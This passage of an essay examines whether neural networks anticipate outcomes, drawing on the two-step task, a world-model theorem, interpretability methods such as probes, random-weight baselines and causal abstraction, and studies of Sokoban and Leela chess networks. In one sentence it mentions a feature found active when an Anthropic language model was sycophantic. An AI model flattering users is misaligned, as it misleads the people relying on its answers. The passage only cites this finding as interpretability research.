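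An experimenter who wants animals to plan therefore has to make planning more rewarding. Akam and colleagues simulated a version in which one state was rewarded 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, with the probabilities swapping every 50 trials. Planners now did better, but a pure cached-value learner also showed the signature of planning. It tended to choose the better action when it already preferred that action strongly, and choosing the better action made rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones more likely. It then repeated its choice after these trials because of its existing preference, not because of what had just happened. Statistical analysis can remove this effect by accounting for whether the choice was the better one at the time.

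The correction does not detect two other strategies. One learner followed four fixed rules. After a reward in *a* it chose A, after a reward in *b* it chose B, after no reward in *a* it chose B, and after no reward in *b* it chose A. Akam and colleagues describe this as essentially a stimulus-response habit, yet it produces the signature strongly. It can be distinguished from a planner only because it ignores everything before the last trial, while the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually.

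The other strategy is much harder to detect. This learner assumes that either *a* or *b* is currently the good state and tracks how likely each is. If it starts undecided and gets a reward in *b*, the probability that *b* is the good state rises to $0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8$. It then follows a fixed rule: choose A if *a* is probably good and B if *b* is. It never works out where an action leads, and its belief concerns a hidden fact about the present, so it is not anticipating in the sense defined above. Yet it behaved very much like a planner and earned about as much reward. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to sessions of 10,000 trials, but people usually complete about 200.

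Akam and colleagues don't think this undermines most results with people, who know from the instructions how the task works and practise too little to discover such shortcuts. The risk is greater with animals after long training. One of their remedies is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A usually leads to *b*. As in the maze with swapped rooms, a fixed rule from good state to action then no longer works.

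The risk should be at least as great with trained networks. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues reported the signature of planning in a recurrent network that had learned the two-step task from reward alone, using a model-free method. They kept its weights fixed during the test, so it must have adapted from trial to trial through its activations. So model-free training can produce a network that does not behave like a simple cached-value learner. But the network had been trained on this kind of task for a long time, and Akam and colleagues would expect a shortcut after long training. It could have been tracking which state was good and following a fixed rule.

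### From general competence to a world model

The shortcuts work because the task is always the same. They would be much less useful to an agent that could reach almost any goal in its world, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem based on this idea in *General agents contain world models*. Their "world model" is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, with a known limit on its error. The term has many uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents (2026)* lists video generators and learned simulators among them.

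They assume a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. We can give it goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its chance of reaching each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, it must succeed at least 72 percent of the time when the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time. Then for any action $a$ and any states $s$ and $s'$, an observer can extract an estimate $\hat P$ of the true probability $P$ from the agent's choices, with

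$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 for $n = 11$ and 0.07 for $n = 101$.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7, but we don't know this number. We give the robot ten tries and a choice between two goals: press a red button first and then open the door at most $r$ times, or press a blue button first and then open it more than $r$ times. For $r = 6$, the red goal has a 35 percent chance of success, so a perfect robot presses blue. For $r = 7$, the chance is 62 percent, so it presses red. From this switch, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More tries narrow the range, but if the robot is imperfect, its switching point is less exact.

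The result does not hold for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that depends only on the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. It only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they see only in part. It also shows that competence at a smaller range of goals is enough. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on its goal and the current state will exceed any fixed limit on failure for some long enough goal. They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, which can show that it knows about one door but not another.

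Richens and colleagues saw uneven competence in their own experiments, where agents learned a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one very small kind of world.

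The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network for two reasons. A badly pushed box can stay stuck for the rest of the level, so the player can't reach every state from every other. The network also has only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment (2026)* studies agents that pursue a single reward, and starts from the fact that their behaviour does not contain full information about their world.

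Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't establish that the agent looks ahead or anticipates. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a model is encoded in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". An agent could have stored a separate value for every action, situation and goal. If those values were good enough, the agent would meet the theorem's conditions without ever working out the consequences of an action, and an observer could still reconstruct the probabilities from its choices.

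One reply is that no real system could store so many values. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the number of sub-goals, as Cifuentes notes, so a truly general agent must produce its choices in some more compact way. A world model combined with a way of using it is an obvious candidate. This limit on storage is a good reason to expect a model inside very general agents, but it is not part of the theorem, whose proof requires competence at only a small set of goals, for which a table would be easy to store.

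The observer also has to assemble the model from the agent's answers to many bets. Each answer shows only that one outcome is more likely than another, and the agent gives each answer in a separate run. Anticipation requires a state that is present while the agent is choosing, but the complete model might not be present in any single run.

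## What evidence from inside a network can settle

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out whether it represents an outcome while it is choosing. Even if a probe can predict from the Sokoban network's activations that a box pushed into the corridor will get stuck, this alone does not show that the network anticipates the stuck box. The table lists the findings that would together support that claim and the rival explanation that each one rules out.

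| What researchers find | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| A probe can read from the activations that the push will trap the box. | The network has no information about the outcome. |
| Probes do worse on the raw board and on untrained copies of the network. | The information was already in the input, and the network only passes it along. |
| Changing these activations changes the moves. | The network has the information but makes no use of it. |
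| The moves change as they should if the network now represents the box as trapped, or as safe. | The activations are only a trigger for the detour, or the change has simply disrupted the network. |
| All this holds on many different boards, including unfamiliar ones. | The activations stand for something narrower that happened to go with trapped boxes on the boards tested. |

Researchers can argue for recall in the same way. Suppose a navigation network passed a red door ten steps ago, and a probe can read this from its activations. The door might still be in view, or the present surroundings might reveal its color, so researchers have to compare the probe's accuracy with how well they can predict the color from the network's current input alone. Editing the activations from "red" to "blue" should then make the network act as though it had passed a blue door.

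### Predictable without a plan

A probe can predict what a system will do later even if nothing in the system concerns the future. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After the model writes 8, a probe can find the 8 in its activations, add 6, and correctly predict 14, the output three steps later. The model needs only the last number and the rule "add 2" to produce each output, so it doesn't need to represent 14 in advance.

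Changing the activations would not necessarily expose the mistake. If an experimenter edits the 8 into a 20, the model continues with 22, 24 and 26, so the output three steps later changes too, as it would if the activations had represented that output. Forcing the model to write 30 where it would have written 10 would be more revealing. A model with 14 as its target might still reach it, but one that only adds 2 will continue with 32 and 34.

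Hanna and Ameisen also cite a 2021 finding by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues that probes can recover information a network never uses. Some of this information comes in with the input. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and these numbers may carry a verb's tense through every layer even if the task has nothing to do with tense.

### Comparing with an untrained network

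In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A scan contains so many spots that some will match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for networks. Researchers should repeat their whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. If $m$ of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the estimated probability of doing so well by chance is

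$$\hat p = \frac{1+m}{B+1}.$$

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, the p-value is about 0.01. If ten of them match it, the p-value rises to about 0.11, which most researchers would not count as a finding.

Comparing a network with copies that have random weights can greatly change how a probe's results should be interpreted. One experiment used probes to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 random copies. A random network's activations still carry information about the words in the review, and a probe can learn which words indicate a positive or negative opinion. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers gave better results than the random copies.

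In another experiment, probes read the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. After passing through layers with random weights, they still accounted for about 38 percent, and the trained layers did only somewhat better. Most of the "map" was therefore there before the model's layers had done anything. (Training had produced the embeddings too, so the model had learned the map, but not by working it out in its later layers.)

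If a probe does equally well on the trained network and on copies with random weights, its success is no evidence that the trained network computed the information, though the network may still contain it. In Sokoban, the board largely determines which boxes will get stuck, so a powerful enough probe could compute the answer even from a random network's scrambled copy of the board.

### Swapping parts between runs

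*Causal abstraction* is a method for testing an account of how a network uses information. Researchers write the account as a small algorithm with named variables and match each variable to a part of the network. They then copy the activations of one part from one run into another, a form of activation patching called an *interchange intervention*. If the account is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's does when they make the same change to the matching variable.

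A version of Sokoban could include some levels with a spare box, where losing one box does no harm. On one account, the network works out whether a push into the corridor would trap the box and whether the player needs that box, and it takes the detour only if both are true. On a rival account, the activations matched to "trapped" are just a signal to take the detour. In each row below, the experimenter copies those activations from one level into a run on another.

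| Level being played | Level copied from | Two-variable account predicts | Detour signal predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push harmless, box needed | Push traps, box needed | detour | detour |
| Push harmless, box spare | Push traps, box needed | short route | detour |
| Push harmless, box needed | Push traps, box spare | detour | short route |

The swap in the top row cannot distinguish between the accounts, though an experimenter would probably try it first. The bottom row is the most striking case. Without a swap, the network takes the short route on both levels, but the copied activations should make it take the detour, because they carry information about a trap into a level where the box matters. If the network does what the two-variable account predicts in 90 of 100 such swaps, its *interchange intervention accuracy* is 90 percent.

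This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe or a disturbance that changes the moves. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose which part of the network to match with each variable.

### When the matching is too flexible

The matched part can be a set of new coordinates instead of a set of units. Researchers translate a layer's activations into these coordinates, make the swap there, and translate back. The translation is usually linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted mix of units, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when any reversible translation is allowed.

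They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm for a task will then fit any network that performs the task. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs never produce the same activations and that every layer can be set to produce any possible output. If the assumptions hold for the Sokoban network, an account that says it looks ahead and one that says it follows wall patterns could both get a perfect score, as long as they predict the same moves on ordinary boards.

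Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. Their test sentences introduced two people and then had one give something to the other, whose name the model had to supply. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible enough translation, the algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A random model's activations still differ from sentence to sentence, so the translation could apparently learn to recognise the order of the names from them and then write back whatever activations produced the right answer.

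In the same experiments, when Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the fit in their largest model became nearly perfect only after the model had learned the task. When they tested a flexible translation on names they hadn't used to fit it, its accuracy was low. So researchers who study Sokoban should fit the translation on some layouts, test it on others, and check that it fails on untrained copies of the network.

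Linear translations are only a partial answer. They sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task. They may also miss information that a network stores in another form, such as the helix some language models use to represent numbers. Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot give a formal reason for trusting the linear results more.

### Several explanations of one network

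More than one account may pass even under strict rules. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. They found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each subnetwork could be read as a combination of logical steps in about 536 ways. When they started from just two candidate algorithms, both fitted, and they found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy.

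The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, presumably because more of the network was in use, but this effect levelled off after four functions. These are toy networks, and nobody has shown that the problem is as bad in a language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why.

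One cause is that networks often do the same job in two places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If a researcher disables $B$, the output is still correct, so $A$ alone seems to explain it. Disabling $A$ instead supports $B$ equally. Preferring the smaller explanation does not help, because the two are equally small. But if the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1, which $B$ alone cannot explain. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $A$ alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.

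Ablation can also lead to the opposite mistake. In the example, someone who disabled only $A$ and saw no change might conclude that the network doesn't use it. Similarly, if disabling the "trapped" activations in the Sokoban network left its moves unchanged, the network might have relied on a second copy of the information.

Several explanations may fit the same network, and whether this matters depends on the question. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. A claim about anticipation doesn't need one either, as long as every explanation that fits the evidence includes a state that the network uses as a representation of the outcome. Two explanations of the Sokoban network may differ on where and in what order it computes that the box will be trapped, while both including that computation. But if another explanation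 that fits contains only rules about wall patterns, the evidence hasn't yet settled whether the network anticipates, and the next experiment should be one for which that explanation and the others give different predictions.

### What the state is about

A network that represents a stuck box might expect the box to get stuck, suppose that it would if pushed, or (if someone had trained the network to lose) want it to. In each case, a state representing a future outcome guides the network's moves, but "it saw the trap coming" describes only the first two. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to identify such attitudes, and not just the active concepts. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. Its ambitious version would produce a running log of what a system believes, wants and supposes, which no existing method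 comes close to doing.

According to Chalmers, most philosophical theories of what a mental state represents appeal to *information*, *use*, or both. A state carries information about whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. Its use is its effect on later processing and behaviour. A probe gives evidence of information, and an intervention gives evidence of use. For example, researchers who trained a network on the board game Othello could read from its activations that a certain square held a black piece. When they changed the activations to those for a white piece, the network's moves changed accordingly. Chalmers thinks the probe and the intervention together make a stronger case than the probe alone.

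He also warns that a feature's label can mislead. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in one of its language models that was active when the model was sycophantic. But a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever the Sokoban network avoids a trap might be part of how the network avoids it rather than a representation of the trap.

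Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that we can support such attributions by studying internal states unless we also study behaviour in many settings. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. When drawing up a budget, a builder may accept that the job will take six months while believing it will take four. The accepted figure could be easy to find in the builder's head, and it affects what the builder does. To tell that it isn't a belief, we would have to change the stakes or the evidence and see whether the builder still relies on it. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to draw this distinction.

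They take their model from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark with a weak electric field, and adjust the field when another fish's signal interferes. Researchers first studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They learned that signals from prey are confined to a small area only after watching fish hunt. When they applied signals to a small area in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

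Friedman and Duede claim that behaviour must come first. They allow that internal methods may produce important results, so they do not hold the more radical view that internal states have no content apart from the behaviour they help to explain. Their claim is still hard to accept for anticipation, because two networks can have the same policy in every setting and differ in whether they represent an outcome. However, interventions already depend on behaviour. In the Sokoban swaps, the evidence is which way the network goes after the experimenter changes its activations. Friedman and Duede are right that a handful of similar levels would be too narrow a test, but researchers can answer this by repeating the swaps in more varied settings.

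The difference between belief and acceptance also matters less for anticipation than for belief. Suppose that, to choose a move, a network merely accepts that a push would trap the box. It still has a state for that outcome and acts on it, so it anticipates the trap, even if we would hesitate to say that it believes anything.

### When a low-level account refutes a higher one

Chalmers considers whether a full low-level account, such as a trace of every addition and multiplication that led to the detour, would make it unnecessary to mention goals or beliefs. He concludes that both kinds of explanation can be worth having. He agrees that the low-level account will often predict a system's actions better, but people might be unable to follow it, it would not give the system's reasons, and it could miss generalisations, as Dennett's Martians did when they followed the stockbroker's fingers.

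As with the debunking arguments about language models, the low-level account refutes the higher-level one only if the two compete, and that depends on what the low-level account contains. Consider two possible wiring diagrams for the detour, both complete. In the first, with the corridor counted as blocked by the box, activity spreads from the player's square to neighbouring open squares but never reaches the square to the left of the box. The network lowers its score for the push because that square is inactive. In the second, a few units respond to the shape of the walls around the corridor and lower the score directly. Both diagrams contain only arithmetic, but the spreading activity in the first is a way of anticipating that the player will be cut off. The second rules out anticipation, because nothing in it depends on whether the player could still get round.

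Finding rules of thumb inside the network would not by itself refute anticipation either. The network might combine several rough rules to estimate whether the player can get round, and be wrong on some boards. If it then used that estimate as information about what the push would lead to, it would still be anticipating, though not very well. The rules count against anticipation when they produce the move directly from the look of the board, without such an estimate.

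## Anticipation in networks that play Sokoban and chess

Sokoban is a good game in which to look for anticipation because mistakes are often permanent. A player in a maze can do well by trying routes and turning back from wrong ones, but a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban stays there, so reacting afterwards is too late. The usual rewards also encourage such mistakes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their network 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 points for finishing the level, and took off 0.1 points for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, even if that box then blocks the other three.

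*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), by Arthur Guez and colleagues, introduced the type of network that both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues studied. It stacks several recurrent layers and runs the whole stack several times before each move. Any planning has to be learned through ordinary model-free training. The version with three layers and three passes per move rivalled programs with built-in planning, such as MuZero. It also solved more levels when experimenters made it stand still at the start, which gave it extra passes before it had to act. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7 percent for six of these *thinking steps*, with a slight decline beyond sixteen.

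The improvement with more time looks like planning, but it could also come from a collection of pattern rules. Some rules might respond to the output of others, so the collection might need several passes to settle.

### Finding a plan in the activations

Many definitions of planning require an explicit model of the world, which this network lacks by design. Bush and colleagues therefore propose three conditions that don't require one. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. To test for this, they train probes for concepts that a plan could consist of, watch how the decoded plan develops, and then change the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

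The researchers probed each square for the direction in which the network will next push a box off it, and for whether the player will later step onto it and from which side. Both depend on what the network does later, so they could label the squares only after each level was over.

For most squares the right answer is "never", so plain accuracy would flatter the probes. If it were right for 90 percent of squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90 percent accurate. Bush and colleagues instead scored the five possible answers separately and averaged the scores. The score for one answer combines precision $P$, the share of the probe's uses of that answer that are right, with recall $R$, the share of squares with that answer that the probe finds:

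$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The lazy probe scores about 0.95 for "never" but 0 for each of the four directions, so its average is only 0.19.

By this measure, the probes that read the network's activations did far better than those that read the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes considerably but made little difference to the activation probes. The network apparently stores what it will do at a square in the activations for that square, so a probe doesn't have to infer it from the neighbouring squares.

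Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board as arrows, which mostly formed paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. Several paths grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In the corridor level, the short route appeared first, and the detour then replaced it. In another level, the network first linked the leftmost box to one target and then to a different one.

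The claim that the network evaluates its plans rests largely on examples like these, which the researchers selected. They also made the network stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels, and found that the decoded plan came steadily closer to what the network eventually did. This result is more systematic, but rules that took time to settle could also produce it. Levels in which walls appear and disappear are more informative because they resemble opening a gap in the far wall. Bush and colleagues show the network forming plans in some of these levels, though a few examples are weaker evidence than a success rate over many levels.

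### Changing the plan

To test whether the decoded plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 25 with a short and a long route for one box. Rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels of each kind. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's list of numbers for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists instead.

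| Layer changed | Player takes long route: probe's list | Player takes long route: random list | Box takes long route: probe's list | Box takes long route: random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists sometimes worked surprisingly well, and success varied greatly among them. This is probably because each level has only two sensible routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send the network along the long one. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, since the random lists almost never worked there. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also changed to form a new plan that followed the long route.

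The researchers had designed these simple levels for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues made similar changes at about 24,000 points in difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the network's action accordingly in 49.3 percent of cases. The figure was 82.5 percent when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without leading to an obvious dead end. Changing the planned direction of the player worked much less often, in 7.1 and 20.7 percent of cases by the same two measures.

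When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the network's activations to make it push a box against a wall, it often didn't make the push if the box had to come away from the wall later. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. If the changed activations only triggered a push, the network should have pushed boxes into dead ends as readily as anywhere else. But the researchers changed only the activations at the square where the box or player stood, so the other squares still contained the old plan, and this conflict may explain some of the failures.

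Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better their probes could read the plan from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given thinking steps. We should expect this correlation if the network uses thinking steps to improve its plan, but many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation would be weak evidence without the interventions.

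### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, even though every step lowers the score. They found 13,702 such cycles in levels of medium difficulty, most of them beginning within the first five steps, and proposed that the cycles give the network time to develop its plan.

Several experiments support this. In hard levels, the decoded plan was worse at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51 percent against 68 percent, and it then improved about 60 percent faster per step. Making the network stand still for six steps at the beginning removed about three quarters of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60 percent of levels, the network's next 30 or more moves were the same as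 they would have been after the cycle. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These versions stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent circling or standing hardly changed.

The delay is useful. Without thinking steps, the network put the first box on a target about four steps too early in levels that it could solve only with those steps.

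Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate. Their experiments show that pacing gives the network useful extra passes and that training favoured it for this reason, but they don't show that the network anticipates a better plan. The network might circle whenever no planned push is strong enough to produce a move. The pacing would then be an instinct in James's sense, because it would serve an end that nothing in the network represents, even though the plan that develops during the pacing does represent future pushes.

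They also found no activity that represented the value of competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the best. This left open how the network could be evaluating plans.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of this by tracing the network's wiring. The network's state has 96 numbers for each square, and each number, read across all the squares, forms a *channel*, a kind of map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels. In 59, which they call *path channels*, activity marks where boxes or the player will go. For example, one channel is active on squares from which a box will later move right. Anyone can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

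Some path channels mark moves that are far in the future. Suppose two boxes will pass through the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A long-term channel for "down" becomes active well before the first box has moved. The corresponding short-term channel becomes active only after that box has passed through. So the network can represent a later move at a square without confusing it with the next one.

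The plan grows through *kernels*, small grids of weights that make activity on one square depend on activity nearby. In the channels for "right", one kernel passes activity from a square to its right-hand neighbour, where the box would be after a push. Another passes it the opposite way, so a path can grow backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles add negative values that stop the growth. The same kernels can carry these negative values back along the path and erase it, and another path may then take its place.

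If two paths lead from the same box, the short-term channels for their directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active.

A simplified example shows why the network prefers short routes. Suppose a path grows by one square per pass from each end. A route of 6 squares joins up after three passes and a route of 10 after five, so the short route has two passes to suppress the long one before the long one joins up. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the strength of the activity doesn't encode a route's length. They used this knowledge to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

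They also tested their account in other ways. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 enabled the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. Four networks trained from different random starting points had the same kinds of kernel. The account is incomplete because the researchers found no clear role for 21 of the channels.

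### Whether the mechanism replaces the plan

The mechanism explains how the network plans, and knowing it in this much detail is no reason to stop talking about plans. It has the parts that planning requires. The path channels contain a sequence of future pushes. The kernels contain information about how a push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. An obstacle further along a path can remove the path before the box has moved, and whatever remains determines the next move.

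In the network, activity reaches squares that the box hasn't visited and affects the first push. Water also finds its way through a maze by spreading and stopping at walls, but nobody says that it plans. Unlike the box, the water has to reach the dead end itself, and its arrival isn't a sign of anything else that will happen there.

The network's routes compete while they are still growing. It doesn't seem to finish several routes, score each and pick the highest, although the word "plan" might suggest that. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity of the path channels to a stored value for an action, since stronger activity favours an action and obstacles reduce that activity. But the network computes the activity from the positions of boxes and walls on each board instead of retrieving a cached value.

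There is good evidence that the network anticipates pushing a box to the right at a certain square, but weaker evidence that it represents a box being stuck forever. Negative activity at a wall seems to mean only that there is no way through. In the corridor level, the player can't get to the left of the box, and the account of obstacles doesn't obviously cover this. It is therefore safer to say that the network dropped the short route and planned a longer one than to say that it saw that the box would get stuck.

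*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks that carry a state from one move to the next with networks that don't. The best network with a carried state used four layers and scored higher than the best one without, which used eight. We should expect this if a network can continue an existing plan instead of working out a new one at every move, but the comparison didn't examine the plans.

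### Chess without outside search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent version of Leela has beaten Stockfish, another leading engine, in major computer tournaments.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network without the search. The network receives one position and computes a probability for each legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Even so, it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained to imitate the results of searches, so it could have learned a very large collection of pattern rules from them.

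Leela's network is a transformer that processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word, so researchers can examine or change the activations for a particular square. Jenner and colleagues used this to study how Leela handles puzzles in which only one move wins. From about 900,000 puzzles, they selected some 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't, because simple rules were less likely to be enough to solve these. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

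In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela computes this line, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

They first tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position that mattered to Leela but hardly affected the weaker network, and copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. They measured the effect on the *log odds* of the correct move,

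$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability Leela gives it. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. They also replaced the activations on squares other than the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Even the most sensitive of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

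Next, they looked at how information moves between squares. A transformer moves it through *attention heads*, each with 4,096 numbers that set how much information each square takes from every other. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Removing this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

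Their remaining evidence comes from a probe that predicted the landing square of the third move, the best move two turns ahead. Given the landing square of Leela's first move, the probe was 92 percent accurate. On a copy of the network with random weights, it was only 15 percent accurate.

Leela seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached. Some of its attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In another experiment, Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would arrive there. In 60 percent of the puzzles they tested, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This makes it less likely that h4 matters only because the rook can already reach it, without Leela representing the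 rook as being there later.

The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. When the reply landed elsewhere, the effects were weaker. Changing the square of the opponent's reply mattered less than changing the square of the third move, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

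### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. These count both players' turns, so the seventh move is the fourth by the side that starts. A probe could still predict the seventh move's landing square better from Leela than from a random network, but the probe's accuracy was low. "Up to seven moves ahead" therefore describes how far ahead Cruz could detect any information, and Leela doesn't reliably work out that many moves.

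The attention head in Leela that carried information back from the third move also seemed to do so from later moves. It responded most strongly when two successive moves landed on the same square and the next landed elsewhere, whether this happened early or late in the line. A separate rule for each number of moves ahead wouldn't explain this reuse. But Leela relied on this head much less for other arrangements of squares, so the head doesn't explain Leela's look-ahead in general.

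Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is better evidence of anticipation than a loss of accuracy, because the choice changes as we would expect if each future move counts in favour of its own line. It also suggests that Leela considers more than one line.

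Cruz says the experiments can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may overlap, since a rule that responds to a pattern of squares can still use a representation of the later move.

Results from a different chess network give some reason for caution. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a model that plays without search is rated 2750 in standard chess but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. The pieces still move as usual, so a network that relied mainly on working out consequences should lose less strength than this one did. Cruz proposes testing Leela on unfamiliar positions and slightly altered rules, which would help show how much its look-ahead depends on familiar patterns.

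### Winning moves that Leela drops

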